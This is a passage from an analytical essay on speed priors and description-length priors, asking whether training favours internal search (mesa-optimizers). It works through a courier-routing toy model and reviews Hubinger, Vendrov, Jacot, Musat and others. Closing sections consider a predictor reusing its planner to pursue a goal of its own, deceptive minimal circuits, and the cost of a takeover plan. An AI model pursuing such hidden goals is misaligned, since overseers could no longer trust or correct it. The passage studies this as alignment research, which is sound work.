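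Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, turned this procedure into a prior. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* describes the procedure, called FAST, which works in phases. In phase i, it runs every program of at most i bits for 2^(i−ℓ) steps. A program therefore first prints x in the phase whose number is its Levin cost, rounded up. The speed prior is

S(x) = Σ 2^(−i) Σ 2^(−ℓ)

where the outer sum runs over the phases and the inner sum over the programs that print x in phase i. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before and gets half the weight. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, justifies this by supposing that a machine with limited computing resources generated the data, so that strings which take longer to compute are less likely.

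Length counts twice in this formula, because a longer program has a lower weight and also needs a later phase. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved that, apart from a constant factor, the formula gives each program a weight of 2^(−2ℓ) / t. They proposed a variant that follows Levin's cost directly:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ) / t

The priors differ in how much extra running time is worth one bit of length:

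| Prior | Weight of one program | Cost in bits | Extra time worth one bit of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 2^(−ℓ) | ℓ | Any amount |
| Filan and colleagues' variant | 2^(−ℓ) / t | ℓ + log₂ t | Twice as long |
| Schmidhuber's original | 2^(−2ℓ) / t | 2ℓ + log₂ t | Four times as long |

Only the variant charges exactly one bit of length per doubling of time, and "speed prior" without further detail means that version here.

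Filan and colleagues also proved that the variant predicts well. Let L be the expected loss of a predictor that knows the true probabilities. Over n symbols, the loss of a predictor that uses the variant exceeds L by at most

2D + 2√(L D)

where D grows only with the logarithm of n. This holds if an algorithm can estimate the true probabilities in polynomial time. If the sequence involves no chance, L is zero and the number of errors grows only logarithmically. Schmidhuber's original has the same guarantee for sequences without chance, but whether it has one for random sequences is an open question.

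Both speed priors are computable, unlike M, but neither is computable in polynomial time. If one were, a fast program could print whichever symbol the prior gave the lower probability at each step. The prior would then be wrong every time about a sequence it is guaranteed to learn quickly. Speed priors are therefore useful mainly as a standard for comparing models.

### The compression argument for search

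A preference for short programs can favour search, as the maze example from Hubinger and colleagues illustrates. A search program is a compressed form of the policy it carries out. Training has to store a way of finding good actions, and the program can work out the relevant details of each situation when it runs.

They expect the largest savings in tasks that vary endlessly in detail but share a common structure. In chess, Go and shogi, the same tree search guided by heuristics works from every position. By contrast, a network trained on random labels can only memorise them, because the labels have no structure to exploit.

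A penalty on running time should disfavour search, because it favours models that learn useful rules during training over models that work them out at run time. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest that a time penalty disfavours mesa-optimizers, whereas a penalty on description length favours them. They do not say how large the time penalty must be to have this effect. A penalty of one bit per doubling of running time is very small.

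### The courier's account

Suppose a learner watches many trips across the courier's town. The learner always has the map and the courier's position and destination, so no model has to store them. The courier always makes the move that a breadth-first search would return. The program sizes below are illustrative, and the search program is slightly smaller than the earlier 2,400-bit route-finder.

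| Model | Length | Steps per prediction | Time charge | Total before errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 2,000 bits | 4,096 | 12 bits | 2,012 bits |
| Table of all positions and destinations | 2,097,152 bits | about 20 | about 4 bits | about 2,097,000 bits |
| Heuristic | 300 bits | 32 | 5 bits | 305 bits |

The heuristic is a policy model like the wall-following rule. Suppose it predicts the right move 95% of the time. If it assigns that move 95% probability and splits the rest evenly among the other three moves, its loss is 0.07 bits when it is right and 5.9 bits when it is wrong, or about 0.37 bits on average. The search and the table make no errors.

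The heuristic's total starts 1,707 bits below the search's, but the gap shrinks by 0.37 bits with each observation, so the search has the lower total after about 4,700 observations. After 10,000, the heuristic's total is 3,961 bits, while the search's is still 2,012. The table never has the lowest total, because the search makes the same predictions with about a thousandth of the bits.

Running time has almost no effect on this result. Without a penalty for running time, the search would overtake the heuristic after about 4,650 observations, so the penalty delays it by only 19 observations. After 10,000 observations, the search would have to run 2^1,949 times more slowly for the heuristic to catch up.

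Strictly speaking, t is the time needed to produce the whole record. For 4,700 observations, every model takes 4,700 times as many steps as it does for one prediction. This adds about 12 bits to each total and leaves the differences between models unchanged.

When the record contains only one route, a plain list of moves takes fewer bits than either the heuristic or the search. At two bits per move, a list of 60 moves takes 120 bits, while the heuristic takes 327 bits including its errors. If every trip follows a new 60-move route, storing the routes takes the fewest bits through the third trip, the heuristic from the fourth to the 77th, and the search from the 78th.

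If a courier repeats the same route every day, search is never worthwhile, because the 120-bit list predicts every trip perfectly. Search has an advantage only if the observations vary, however many there are.

### When the heuristic keeps its lead

The number of observations that search needs depends strongly on the heuristic's accuracy:

| Heuristic's error rate | Loss per prediction | Search leads after |
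|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.013 bits | 131,000 observations |
| 1% | 0.10 bits | 17,700 observations |
| 5% | 0.37 bits | 4,700 observations |
| 10% | 0.63 bits | 2,700 observations |
| 20% | 1.04 bits | 1,600 observations |

The time charge accounts for only 0.4% of the observations needed in each row. The difference in length accounts for the rest.

A learner can also improve its heuristic. Suppose that 500 more bits, perhaps for clauses about yards and dead ends, reduce the error rate from 5% to 1% without adding many steps. A learner with a speed prior then favours the longer heuristic after about 1,900 observations, and full search only after about 12,500. In general, each good heuristic between the simplest rule and a full search delays the switch to search. If some short heuristic makes no errors, the learner never switches to search.

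Random mistakes by the courier also increase the number of observations search needs to overtake the heuristic. Suppose the courier makes the best move 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three moves at random. Search then has a loss of 0.63 bits per move and the heuristic 0.82. The gap between them shrinks from 0.37 bits to 0.19, so search needs about 8,900 observations. If the courier makes the best move only 70% of the time, search needs about 21,000.

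The result can reverse if the courier makes systematic mistakes. If the courier actually follows the heuristic, the heuristic predicts every choice correctly and the search is wrong 5% of the time, so the search falls further behind as observations accumulate. The studies of fielders and chess players suggest that real people fall between these cases, with some behaviour close to a simple rule and some that takes look-ahead to predict.

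All these figures depend on the program sizes, which depend on the language. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that any prior can count as a preference for simplicity, because some language gives the shortest descriptions to whatever the prior makes most likely. If the learner's language has a built-in function for shortest paths, and the search program therefore takes only 150 bits, its total is 162 bits and it beats the heuristic from the first observation. Nobody knows which of these sizes is more realistic for a neural network. A network's "language" is its architecture and training method, and a search that takes a few lines of code may be hard to express in its weights.

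### Brute-force search gains nothing

Suppose a model needs an answer of k bits, such as a route. It can store the answer, which adds k bits to its length. Or it can try all 2^k possibilities until one passes a test, which multiplies its running time by 2^k and, at one bit per doubling, adds k bits to the time penalty. Brute-force search therefore has no advantage over storing the answer, and it also needs code for the test and time to run it.

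*exorcizing the speed prior*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, uses this to argue that a speed prior should not favour internal optimizers. To cover cleverer searches, the post assumes that any knowledge which speeds up a search takes as many bits to store as it saves in running time. An internal optimizer would then never be more probable than a program that contained the answer. The post calls the argument "very fake" and offers it in the hope that it might inspire real mathematics.

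If some search does better than this assumption allows, the speed prior favours it. Suppose the answer has 1,000 bits, but a local search, which improves a guess step by step, finds it in 2^500 steps. Leaving out the code for the test and the search, the costs are:

| Prior | Store the answer | Brute-force search | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 1,000 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| One bit per doubling | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 500 bits |
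| Schmidhuber's original | 2,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 500 bits |

One bit per doubling of running time is therefore the lowest penalty at which brute-force search has no advantage over storing the answer. Schmidhuber's original speed prior penalises time less relative to length, so it favours even brute-force search over a stored answer. A penalty above one bit per doubling would favour storing the answer over brute force, though a good enough search could still be favoured over storage.

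A reply to the post offers solving systems of linear equations as a counterexample to the post's assumption. Brute force takes time that grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, but Gaussian elimination takes only polynomial time, and its program is the same length for a system of any size. In a Lights Out puzzle with 2,500 buttons, the speed prior's penalty is 2,500 bits for either storing the solution or trying every set of buttons. If a program for elimination is 1,000 bits long, its penalty is about 1,033 bits, because billions of steps add only about 33.

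A speed prior favours methods that are both short and fast, whether or not they search. It favours elimination, for instance, which doesn't compare any plans. It could still favour internal optimizers, because some planning problems have a search algorithm that is much faster than brute force. In the example, breadth-first search finds a 60-move route in 4,096 steps, whereas brute force would have to search 2^120 sequences of moves.

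Achille and Soatto prove a result that resembles the post's assumption. They consider a universal solver, which in principle can solve any task whose solutions it can check, and ask how much faster training can make it. The logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the amount of information that the training data share with the solution. Each relevant bit can therefore at most halve the solver's time. But they measure the speed-up against a search through all programs, which would already find a short method such as elimination. Their result therefore does not limit how much faster such a method can be than trying every answer.

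### Using the same search many times

The tie between storage and brute force also depends on needing only one answer. Storing 100 different 60-move routes takes 12,000 bits. Finding all 100 by brute force takes 100 times as long as finding one, which adds less than seven bits to the original 120. Even with a 1,000-bit program to generate and test routes, brute force has a lower total in bits than storage when there are ten or more routes.

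Nobody could run this program. At a billion billion steps per second, trying 2^120 sequences would take about 42 billion years, roughly three times the age of the universe. The speed prior penalises this by only 120 bits, the same as for 15 characters of ordinary text. So a speed prior can rank a model highly even when the model is far too slow to use.

A reply to Carauleanu (2021), *Should we rely on the speed prior for safety?*, gives chess endgames as a real example of the choice between storing and computing. Databases that list the best move in every endgame position can take petabytes, while a program that computes the moves takes only kilobytes. The reply suggests that a learner penalised for both space and time would store the most common endgames and compute the rest.

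However, a prior that adds a one-bit penalty for each doubling of running time would not favour storing endgames. One megabyte of stored endgames adds about 8 million bits to the program's length, so it would have to make the program 2^8,000,000 times faster to be worthwhile. People store endgames because waiting matters far more to them than it does under this prior. A learner would do the same only if its penalty for time grew much faster than the logarithm of running time.

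### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues faced the question of what to charge a goal model for planning when they compared "device" and "agent" descriptions of a triangle moving on a grid. Each description is a mixture, a weighted average of the probabilities that many models give to the observed moves. If d stands for a device and u for a goal, the mixtures are

P(moves | device) = Σ w_d P(moves | d)

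P(moves | agent) = Σ w_u P(moves | u)

where the weights w in each sum add up to 1. The two descriptions start with equal probability. After seeing the moves, the probability that the triangle is an agent is P(moves | agent) divided by the sum of the two.

A device has 24 contexts, each defined by its last move and the kind of cell ahead. There are about 280 trillion ways to assign a definite move to every context, and devices can also deviate from their usual move. Averaging over all these devices gives a move the probability (k + 1)/(n + 4), where n is the number of times the triangle has been in that context before and k is the number of those times it made that move. For example, a move that the triangle made on all five earlier visits gets 6/9, or 67%.

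The agent mixture gives each of the four balloons a weight of one quarter. For each balloon, the model assumes that the triangle makes a best move with some fixed but unknown probability. Averaging over that probability puts the chance that the next move is a best one at (best moves so far + 1) / (moves so far + 2). After 20 best moves in a row, this chance is 21/22, or about 95%. If several moves are equally good, they share it.

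The table gives the loss of each description in nats, and how many times slower the agent description could be before a charge of one bit per doubling cancelled its lead:

| Triangle's behaviour | Device | Agent | Slowdown that cancels the agent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | None, the device leads |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | None, the device leads |
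| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 940 times |
| Takes a slow route to the blue balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 | 98,000 times |
| Changes balloons on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 | 700 trillion times |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | None, the device leads |

For the random moves, both descriptions do slightly worse than guessing evenly, which would give a loss of 138.6 nats. The result for changing balloons depends on using a version of the agent mixture that allows the goal to change. With a fixed goal, the agent description has a loss of 92.1 nats, much worse than the device description, so wrongly assuming that the goal is fixed makes a goal-directed path look as if a device produced it.

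The scores do not count the computation needed to solve each balloon's planning problem against the agent description. The researchers consider a speed prior on devices, which would penalise a device for its computation, while an agent could, in their words, use the Bellman equation "for free". If every device also had a description as an agent, then "everything may look like an agent" under this prior.

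A length-only prior avoids most of this problem. One possible device is a program that contains a planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of the planner to the description. A speed prior also penalises that device for the time it takes to run the planner, but it does not apply this penalty to the agent description.

Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by giving a goal of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ). In the courier's town, a 10-bit destination would then have weight 2^(−20). But this extra penalty depends only on the length of the goal's description, so it is the same whether the planner needs four thousand steps or four billion.

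Penalising the agent description for the planner's steps would be more direct. Suppose the grid has 400 squares and the run to the magenta balloon takes 25 moves. A breadth-first search for each of the four balloons takes at most 6,400 checks in total, while a device needs about 25 steps to look up its moves. At that maximum, the agent description is 256 times slower, which adds eight bits to its penalty and reduces its lead from 9.9 bits to 1.9.

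Value iteration with 40 sweeps would take 256,000 steps. Its speed penalty would be 13.3 bits larger than the device's, so the device description would lead by 3.4 bits. The same behaviour can therefore look like an agent's or a device's, depending on which planning algorithm the observer uses. The choice of algorithm matters less for the longer run to the blue balloon, where the agent description leads by 16.6 bits and would still lead by 4.7 bits after the speed penalty for value iteration.

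The length of the planner's code matters much more. The scores don't include it either, and the agent description's largest lead in any run is 49 bits. If a planner takes 2,000 bits and a device program 300, as in the courier's account, the device description wins every run in the table. The planner would need a much longer and more varied record to make up for its extra length.

Harder planning problems do not change this result much. For a courier with 20 parcels, finding the best order took about 420 million steps, compared with 210 for going to the nearest address each time. The speed prior penalises the exact planner by an extra 21 bits for this difference. If the exact planner saves 0.37 bits per prediction, it makes up for the penalty after 57 observations.

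## Stricter limits on computation

The logarithmic speed prior's penalty for running time is only seven bits larger for the courier's search program than for the heuristic. A stricter learner might penalise every step of every prediction by one bit. Each prediction by search would then add 4,096 bits to the total. The heuristic would add 32 bits for its steps and an average of 0.37 for its errors. The full table would add 21 bits, because it takes one step to read each of the 20 bits that give the position and destination, and one more to output the move.

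| Model | Length | Added per prediction | Total after 1,000 predictions | Total after 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 2,000 bits | 4,096 bits | 4.1 million bits | 819 million bits |
| Full table | 2,097,152 bits | 21 bits | 2.1 million bits | 6.3 million bits |
| Heuristic | 300 bits | 32.4 bits | 33,000 bits | 6.5 million bits |

Search never overtakes the heuristic. It starts 1,700 bits behind and falls about 4,064 bits further behind with every prediction. The table starts 2.1 million bits behind, but it gains 11.4 bits per prediction and overtakes the heuristic after about 184,000 predictions.

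The penalty per step matters more here than the amount of data. For each prediction, search takes 4,064 more steps than the heuristic and avoids 0.37 bits of error, so it can catch up only if the penalty is no more than one bit per 11,000 steps. Search overtakes the heuristic after about 10,500 predictions if the penalty is one bit per 20,000 steps, but never overtakes it if the penalty is one bit per 10,000 steps.

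The result also assumes that the model searches again before every move. A model that stores the distances from its first search needs only four steps for each later move of the trip. Even then, it runs in fewer steps than the heuristic only on trips of at least 145 moves. If the courier always goes to the same destination and the model keeps the distances from trip to trip, its total number of steps falls below the heuristic's after about 205 predictions.

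### Four ways to limit computation

A learner can limit total running time, circuit size, circuit depth, or the computation available for each prediction. These limits can favour different models, even when every model has to be exactly right.

If only running time counts, not length, the table is best, taking 21 steps in a known town. If the town can also vary, with each of the 1,024 squares open or blocked, a table still needs only about 1,045 steps to read its input and answer, but it would have 2^1044 entries.

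Circuit size is the number of gates, and each round of a search needs its own gates. Spreading the distances outward from the destination and reading off the move takes roughly 15 gates per square in each round. The search circuit therefore needs about 1.5 million gates if no route is longer than 100 moves, and 15 million if routes can be up to 1,000 moves. A table for one town takes about two million gates, so which is smaller depends on the length of the longest route. If the town can vary, the search circuit stays the same size but the table becomes impossibly large.

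Circuit depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. With two-input gates, a table for one town is about 25 gates deep, and one covering every possible town would be more than 1,000 deep. The doubling method, which finds all routes at once by joining short routes into longer ones, is fewer than 200 gates deep, although it needs a few trillion gates in total. A limit on depth can therefore favour a parallel planning method over a table.

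A fixed budget limits the number of steps per prediction but adds no penalty for steps within that limit. With 5,000 steps, the courier's search fits, and the choice between it and the heuristic depends on description length and prediction loss. A full search does not fit in 1,000 steps, but the model could examine the 221 squares within ten moves of the courier and use a heuristic beyond them.

| Limit | One known town | Any town of this size |
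|---|---|---|
| Running time only | Table | Table, though nobody could store it |
| Circuit size | Table or search, depending on the longest route | Search, or another general method |
| Circuit depth, two-input gates | Table | Parallel route-joining |
| Fixed budget | Shortest accurate model that fits | Search if it fits, otherwise a partial search or heuristic |

### The minimal-circuit conjecture

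Hubinger and colleagues argue that a time penalty disfavours mesa-optimizers. This is the basis for what they call a speculative conjecture that a circuit is not a mesa-optimizer if it solves a problem with the fewest possible gates or the least possible depth.

The any-town case is some evidence against the conjecture, since the smallest known kind of exact circuit for it resembles a search. But a smaller circuit might exist, and finding the smallest one is very hard. Jacot (2025) points out in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* that no known method is much better than trying every circuit. Whether spreading distances counts as search also depends on the definition.

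The toy model by Hubinger and colleagues leads to a more precise condition. With P bits to spend on N situations, training chooses the amount of run-time optimization x that maximises (P − f(x)) / N + x. In the earlier example, every bit of x cost the same. Suppose instead that stronger search gets harder and harder to build, so that f(x) = 10x². The best x is where one more bit costs exactly N bits of training, which gives 20x = N. For P = 10,000 the results are:

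| Situations | Best x | Optimization per situation | Without run-time optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 bits | 1,000.25 bits | 1,000 bits |
| 100 | 5 bits | 102.5 bits | 100 bits |
| 1,000 | 31.6 bits | 31.6 bits | 10 bits |

In the last row the condition would give 50 bits, but that costs 25,000 bits of training and only 10,000 are available.

Hubinger and colleagues mention in a footnote that the learned program's computing power also limits x. Getting 31.6 bits of optimization by brute force requires comparing about 3.3 billion candidates before every action. A program that can compare only 1,000 candidates gets about 10 bits, and the total for 1,000 situations falls from 31.6 bits to 19, which is still nearly twice what training achieves without search. In a varied environment, then, a limit on computation reduces how much search is worthwhile, but not necessarily to zero.

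### Does the smallest circuit have to search?

A few months after the conjecture, Evan Hubinger argued against part of it in the post *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*. The post is mainly about deception, but its argument depends on a claim about search. It considers tasks such as classifying an image according to a given set of training examples. The fastest way to handle all such tasks may be what people already do, which is to train a model on the examples, a process that searches over models, and then run it.

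Hubinger then merges the tasks into a single task that starts by picking one of the original tasks at random. A circuit does well on the merged task exactly when it does well on average over the original tasks, so the smallest circuit is the same for both. If the smallest circuit for the whole set searches, then so does the smallest circuit for this single merged task.

As a commenter pointed out, this merging step works for any property of a circuit, so it gives no reason to believe that the smallest circuit for the set searches. Hubinger supports that premise by arguing that a lookup table grows with each new task, while a learning algorithm stays the same size. The table is probably the smallest circuit when there are few tasks, but after enough tasks it is larger than the learning algorithm.

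Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, found the premise strange. People use machine learning to recognise images because they can't write a program that does it directly. Such a program would be faster than learning the task again each time. Selecting the fastest program should therefore favour one that stores the result of a search over one that runs the search. A program for several tasks could first identify the task and then run a stored policy for it. In a predictable environment, it would need only the best sequence of actions instead of a whole policy, like the 120-bit list for a courier who repeats one route.

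Hubinger answered that a giant table has far too many gates to be a minimal circuit. Even when only speed counts, some sets of tasks are too large for a table, because looking up an entry also takes time. His example is finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex function, a bowl-shaped curve or surface. He would be surprised if anything were faster than a method like gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill.

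For some convex functions, a formula gives the lowest point without any search. The lowest point of ax² + bx + c, for positive a, is at x = −b/2a. No elementary formula gives the lowest point of eˣ + x², which is near x = −0.352, but a program can find it by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. In each round, the program checks whether the slope at the middle is positive or negative and keeps the half that contains the lowest point. Twenty rounds reduce an interval of length 1 to less than a millionth.

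Shah agreed that a table would not work for infinitely many inputs, but still expected the fastest program to be a combination of very good heuristics that solve the problem directly. On this view, designers resort to learning when nobody knows enough to write those heuristics down.

Shah's expectation holds only if good heuristics exist. The results on compact planning problems suggest that some tasks have none, though a search circuit for those tasks can't be small either. The growth argument is strongest for tasks that are too varied for a lookup table but have a fairly efficient general method, such as finding routes through arbitrary towns.

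### Gradient descent on a fixed budget

Nobody trains networks by finding the smallest circuit. In 2022, Ivan Vendrov argued that gradient descent, the usual training method, does not select for search because it works within a fixed amount of computation. Human programmers usually want the shortest program that solves a problem exactly, since their time is worth more than the computer's, and that program is often a search with a simple objective. Gradient descent instead adjusts a computation's parameters to find the best approximate answer within set limits, which might be 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results.

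Under these conditions, replacing a policy with a search for that policy shortens the description, but gradient descent hardly favors shorter descriptions. The search also uses computation that the network could have used to run a better policy. Vendrov therefore expected something more like a diffuse collection of heuristics.

Vendrov allowed for an exception in randomized mazes, where the network can't exploit any regularities. There may be no method that takes less computation than search, and a preference for simplicity could then favor search. The network that learned to search in Sokoban fits this exception, since its puzzles varied and offered few shortcuts. The argument also doesn't rule out controllers such as thermostats, which pursue a target without comparing plans. And it might not apply to future training methods that heavily compress the learned program, as evolution does when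 it specifies a brain through a much smaller genome.

John Wentworth replied that Vendrov was thinking of brute-force search. Efficient problem solvers reuse the solutions of subproblems and get hints by solving an easier version of the problem first. These techniques work for a very wide range of problems, so a network could learn them once and use them everywhere. Search is also recursive, since solving a problem involves solving smaller problems of the same kind.

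The courier's problem has a simple hint of this sort, which is the distance to the destination ignoring the buildings. This is never longer than the real distance, and A* can use it to decide which squares to examine first. For a destination nine squares east and two north across open ground, A* can find a route by examining 11 squares, or 44 checks. Following the stored route then brings the whole trip to about 54 steps, compared with 352 for the heuristic. In a town full of dead ends, the hint is often misleading, and A* may have to examine most of the squares.

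Vendrov and Wentworth disagree partly about what counts as search. By Vendrov's definition, a person who considers a few dozen possibilities and otherwise relies on analogies and abstractions is doing little search, while by Wentworth's broader definition the same person is searching well. Vendrov's computation budget is a good argument against the idea that a network compares millions of plans in one pass, but a much weaker one against methods that cover twice the distance with each layer.

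### Which limit resembles training

An ordinary transformer that doesn't write out its reasoning takes the same number of steps for every prediction, and training doesn't reward it for finishing early. The fixed budget is therefore the closest match of the four limits. Training also favours some computations within that budget over others, and theorists have related this preference to both circuit size and program length.

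Jacot studied residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to a running result, as in a transformer. He proved that minimising a certain weighted sum of the parameters gives a circuit that fits the data with at most about the square of the smallest possible number of gates. A task that needs 1,000 gates might end up with a million. One side of the proof uses a measure that also favours shallow circuits. A thousand gates count as 1,000 in a single layer, about 3,200 in ten equal layers and 10,000 in a hundred. Jacot suspects that the preference for shallow circuits comes from the method of proof. He has not proved that gradient descent finds these circuits.

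According to Jacot, preferring small circuits gives worse results than preferring short programs mainly when a program's running time is much greater than its length. The exact planner for a courier with 20 parcels is such a program, since it is a few thousand bits long and takes 420 million steps to run.

The preference is different in looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly. Training usually includes weight decay, which keeps weights small. Musat (2026) proved in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* that if the shortest program for a task has K bits, the smallest total weight of a looped network with fixed-precision weights that performs the task grows in proportion to K / log₂ K. The formula does not include running time.

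As a rough illustration, storing the courier's 2,000-bit search program this way takes about 180 weights of the smallest non-zero size, while storing the table takes about 100,000. The formula is exact only in the limit of very long programs. The result differs from Jacot's because a loop can reuse one set of weights for 100 rounds of search, whereas a network without loops needs a separate set for each round. Musat's theorem describes the best possible network and does not establish whether training reaches it.

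Experiments with trained networks also show a preference for simplicity. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) found that as the training data grew, networks moved from simple shortcuts to more complex features in the same order as an ideal learner that minimises description length plus prediction loss. Learning the courier's heuristic first and search later would follow the same pattern, although their tests involved choosing features rather than planning.

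*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reviews evidence that transformers are biased towards functions whose output rarely changes when one part of the input changes. This bias could make exact planning less likely, because closing a bridge on the far side of town can reverse the courier's best move. Such a closure doesn't affect the wall-following rule, which uses only the neighbouring squares and the direction of the destination.

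### When a network learns the heuristic instead

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether training produces only a heuristic. The models had to decide which points in a network of links are connected. The exact method extends known connections step by step, and each layer can triple the distance covered. The paper proves, for a simplified transformer, that L layers can handle distances of up to 3^L links and no more. Two layers cover nine links, and seven would cover any route in the courier's town.

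The heuristic treats two points as connected if both have many links, without checking for a route between them. Two-layer transformers trained on random networks were almost perfect on new networks of the same kind, but they got nearly every case wrong when the points formed two separate chains. Two layers should have been enough for these chains, because no two points in the same chain were more than nine links apart.

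Ye and colleagues traced the failure to the training data. Examples the network can solve within its computation limit strengthen the exact method, while harder examples strengthen the heuristic. When they removed the harder examples, both the simplified and the standard transformers learned the exact method. So a fixed limit on computation does not rule out the general solution, but training on problems that exceed the limit can teach the network a shortcut that it also uses on easier ones.

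Large language models have enough layers for fairly long computations. A construction in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) needs 38 layers to decide whether two of 1,024 points are connected.

Trained models don't seem to use their layers this way. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped or altered layers in Llama and Qwen models to see which later computations changed. The second half of the layers mostly refined the prediction for the current word. The models did not use more layers for questions that took more reasoning steps, and deeper models seemed to spread the same computation over more layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found no significant increase in effective depth in models trained to write long chains of reasoning. These models' better results presumably come from the extra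 passes through the layers that written reasoning allows.

Adding more steps to a finished model doesn't reliably help either. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, made trained models run some of their layers twice, which increased the computation per word by about a quarter. After the same short additional training, the loop raised the score of a model with 0.8 billion parameters on mathematics problems from 44.2% to 48.3%. It made no significant difference in models with four or nine billion parameters. Loops do help when a model learns to use them during a long initial training. The available computation therefore limits how much a model can search, but whether the model uses that computation depends on its training.

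Writing out its reasoning lets a model get around the fixed limit on computation, which weakens the implicit penalty on search. Hubinger and colleagues expected this of any system that can save intermediate results. If training then subtracts some reward for every word, the limit becomes more like the charge per step in the courier's account, and the outcome depends on how the reward lost per word compares with the value of a better answer.

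### Replacing search with training

Extra training can replace some search. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method of self-play and tree search, then varied how many positions the search examined before each move. On a nine-by-nine board, each tenfold increase in training computation made up for about a fifteenfold reduction in search.

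At this rate, about 200 times as much training replaces a search of 512 positions with an evaluation of one. Whether the extra training reduces total computation depends on how many moves the program chooses. Ten times as much training adds nine times the original training computation and cuts the search computation for each move by fourteen fifteenths. If the original training used as much computation as the original search uses over a million moves, the extra training reduces total computation after about 9.6 million moves.

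Jones had expected that improving play through search would take much less compute. His explanation for the result, which resembles the toy model by Hubinger and colleagues, is that search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play across all of them.

More recent measurements show the opposite trade, in which using more computation to produce an output makes up for a smaller model. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) found that a small image generator with enough search can outperform a larger one without it. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that the best way to divide computation between training a language model and drawing several answers from it was to train a much smaller model on far more text than usual and draw many answers. The computation that produces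 one answer from a model with 70 billion parameters can produce 70 answers from a model with one billion. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 97%.

This calculation counts a problem as solved if any of the answers is right, so someone still has to recognise the right one. A chess program can compare moves by where they lead. An observer who generates 70 guesses about the courier's next move can check them before the courier moves only by asking which guess best serves the courier's goal. That check is useful only to the extent that the courier acts on the goal, and a courier who follows a wall out of habit will often make a move that fails the check.

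## Whether a planner inside a predictor is an agent

Suppose a predictor of the courier runs a full breadth-first search before every answer. It contains an internal optimizer, as Hubinger and colleagues define the term. Whether it is also an agent depends on whether it chooses its output for its effects on the world. A delivery robot running the same search for the same destination would be choosing this way, because when the search returns "north", the robot goes north to get there. The predictor uses that result to forecast that the courier will probably go north, and it doesn't choose the forecast for its effects.

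One way to tell a plain predictor from a system with its own preferences is to change what its forecasts cause. Suppose the town hall closes a bridge whenever the forecast is "north". A plain predictor would change its forecast only if the closure changed where the courier goes. A system that preferred to keep the bridge open would avoid forecasting "north" even when north was the most likely move.

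### Reuse and misdirection

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system able to reason about optimizers might reuse the same machinery to optimize for goals of its own. Besides a planner and a new goal, this would require some other part of the system to call the planner when the task isn't to predict a person, and the resulting plan would have to influence the system's answers.

A predictor may be very good at planning but mediocre at inferring what people want. If it happens to get the goals right in training, its predictions look excellent, but in a new situation it may output a competent plan for the wrong goal. For example, a courier might deliver to a bakery every morning, and the predictor might store the goal as the bakery's location rather than the bakery itself. When the bakery moves, the predictor still outputs the shortest route to the old location. As a forecast, this is an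 ordinary error that new data can correct. But if a robot carries out the forecasts, it will go to the wrong address.

A person's goal can't always be inferred from their behaviour alone. A courier who always makes the best move for one goal acts the same as a courier who always makes the worst move for the opposite goal, and the two descriptions are about equally long. A predictor can use either, because they give the same forecasts. The difference matters if someone extracts the inferred goal from the model and gives it to a better planner, which might then pursue the opposite of what the courier wanted.

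### What a second goal costs

A model that already contains a planner could need only a short addition to its description to pursue a goal of its own. The courier's search program takes 2,000 bits, but once a model contains it, specifying another of the 1,024 squares as the goal takes only 10 more. A model with no planner would need 2,010 extra bits to pursue a destination of its own.

This is an inference from the courier's account, not an established result, and it doesn't count all the bits required. The model also needs a rule for when to switch goals and a way for the new plan to affect its answers. If these take another 40 bits, the total is 50, and a prior based only on length makes the altered model about a quadrillion times less probable than the original.

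Data can add to this penalty. At β = 1, the courier in the earlier example made the best first move with a probability of 79% and each alternative with 11%. A model that plans for the wrong destination therefore loses about 2.9 bits whenever the courier makes the best move for the right destination and the model assigned the highest probability to a different move. Four such moves add 11.5 bits to the penalty. But if the second goal takes effect only in situations that the data don't cover, it never causes a wrong prediction in training, and the penalty stays at 50 bits however much data the learner has.

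In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues use similar arithmetic to argue that agentic behaviour is unlikely to arise in a predictor. Ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" make a theory 1,024 times less probable, and they expect elaborate agentic behaviour to need many more. They also expect it to make predictions worse, because a network with limited computation would have less available for other work if it used some on a takeover plan. If the network already used a planner to model people, agentic behaviour would need fewer extra bits but just as much computation.

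### Krueger's argument

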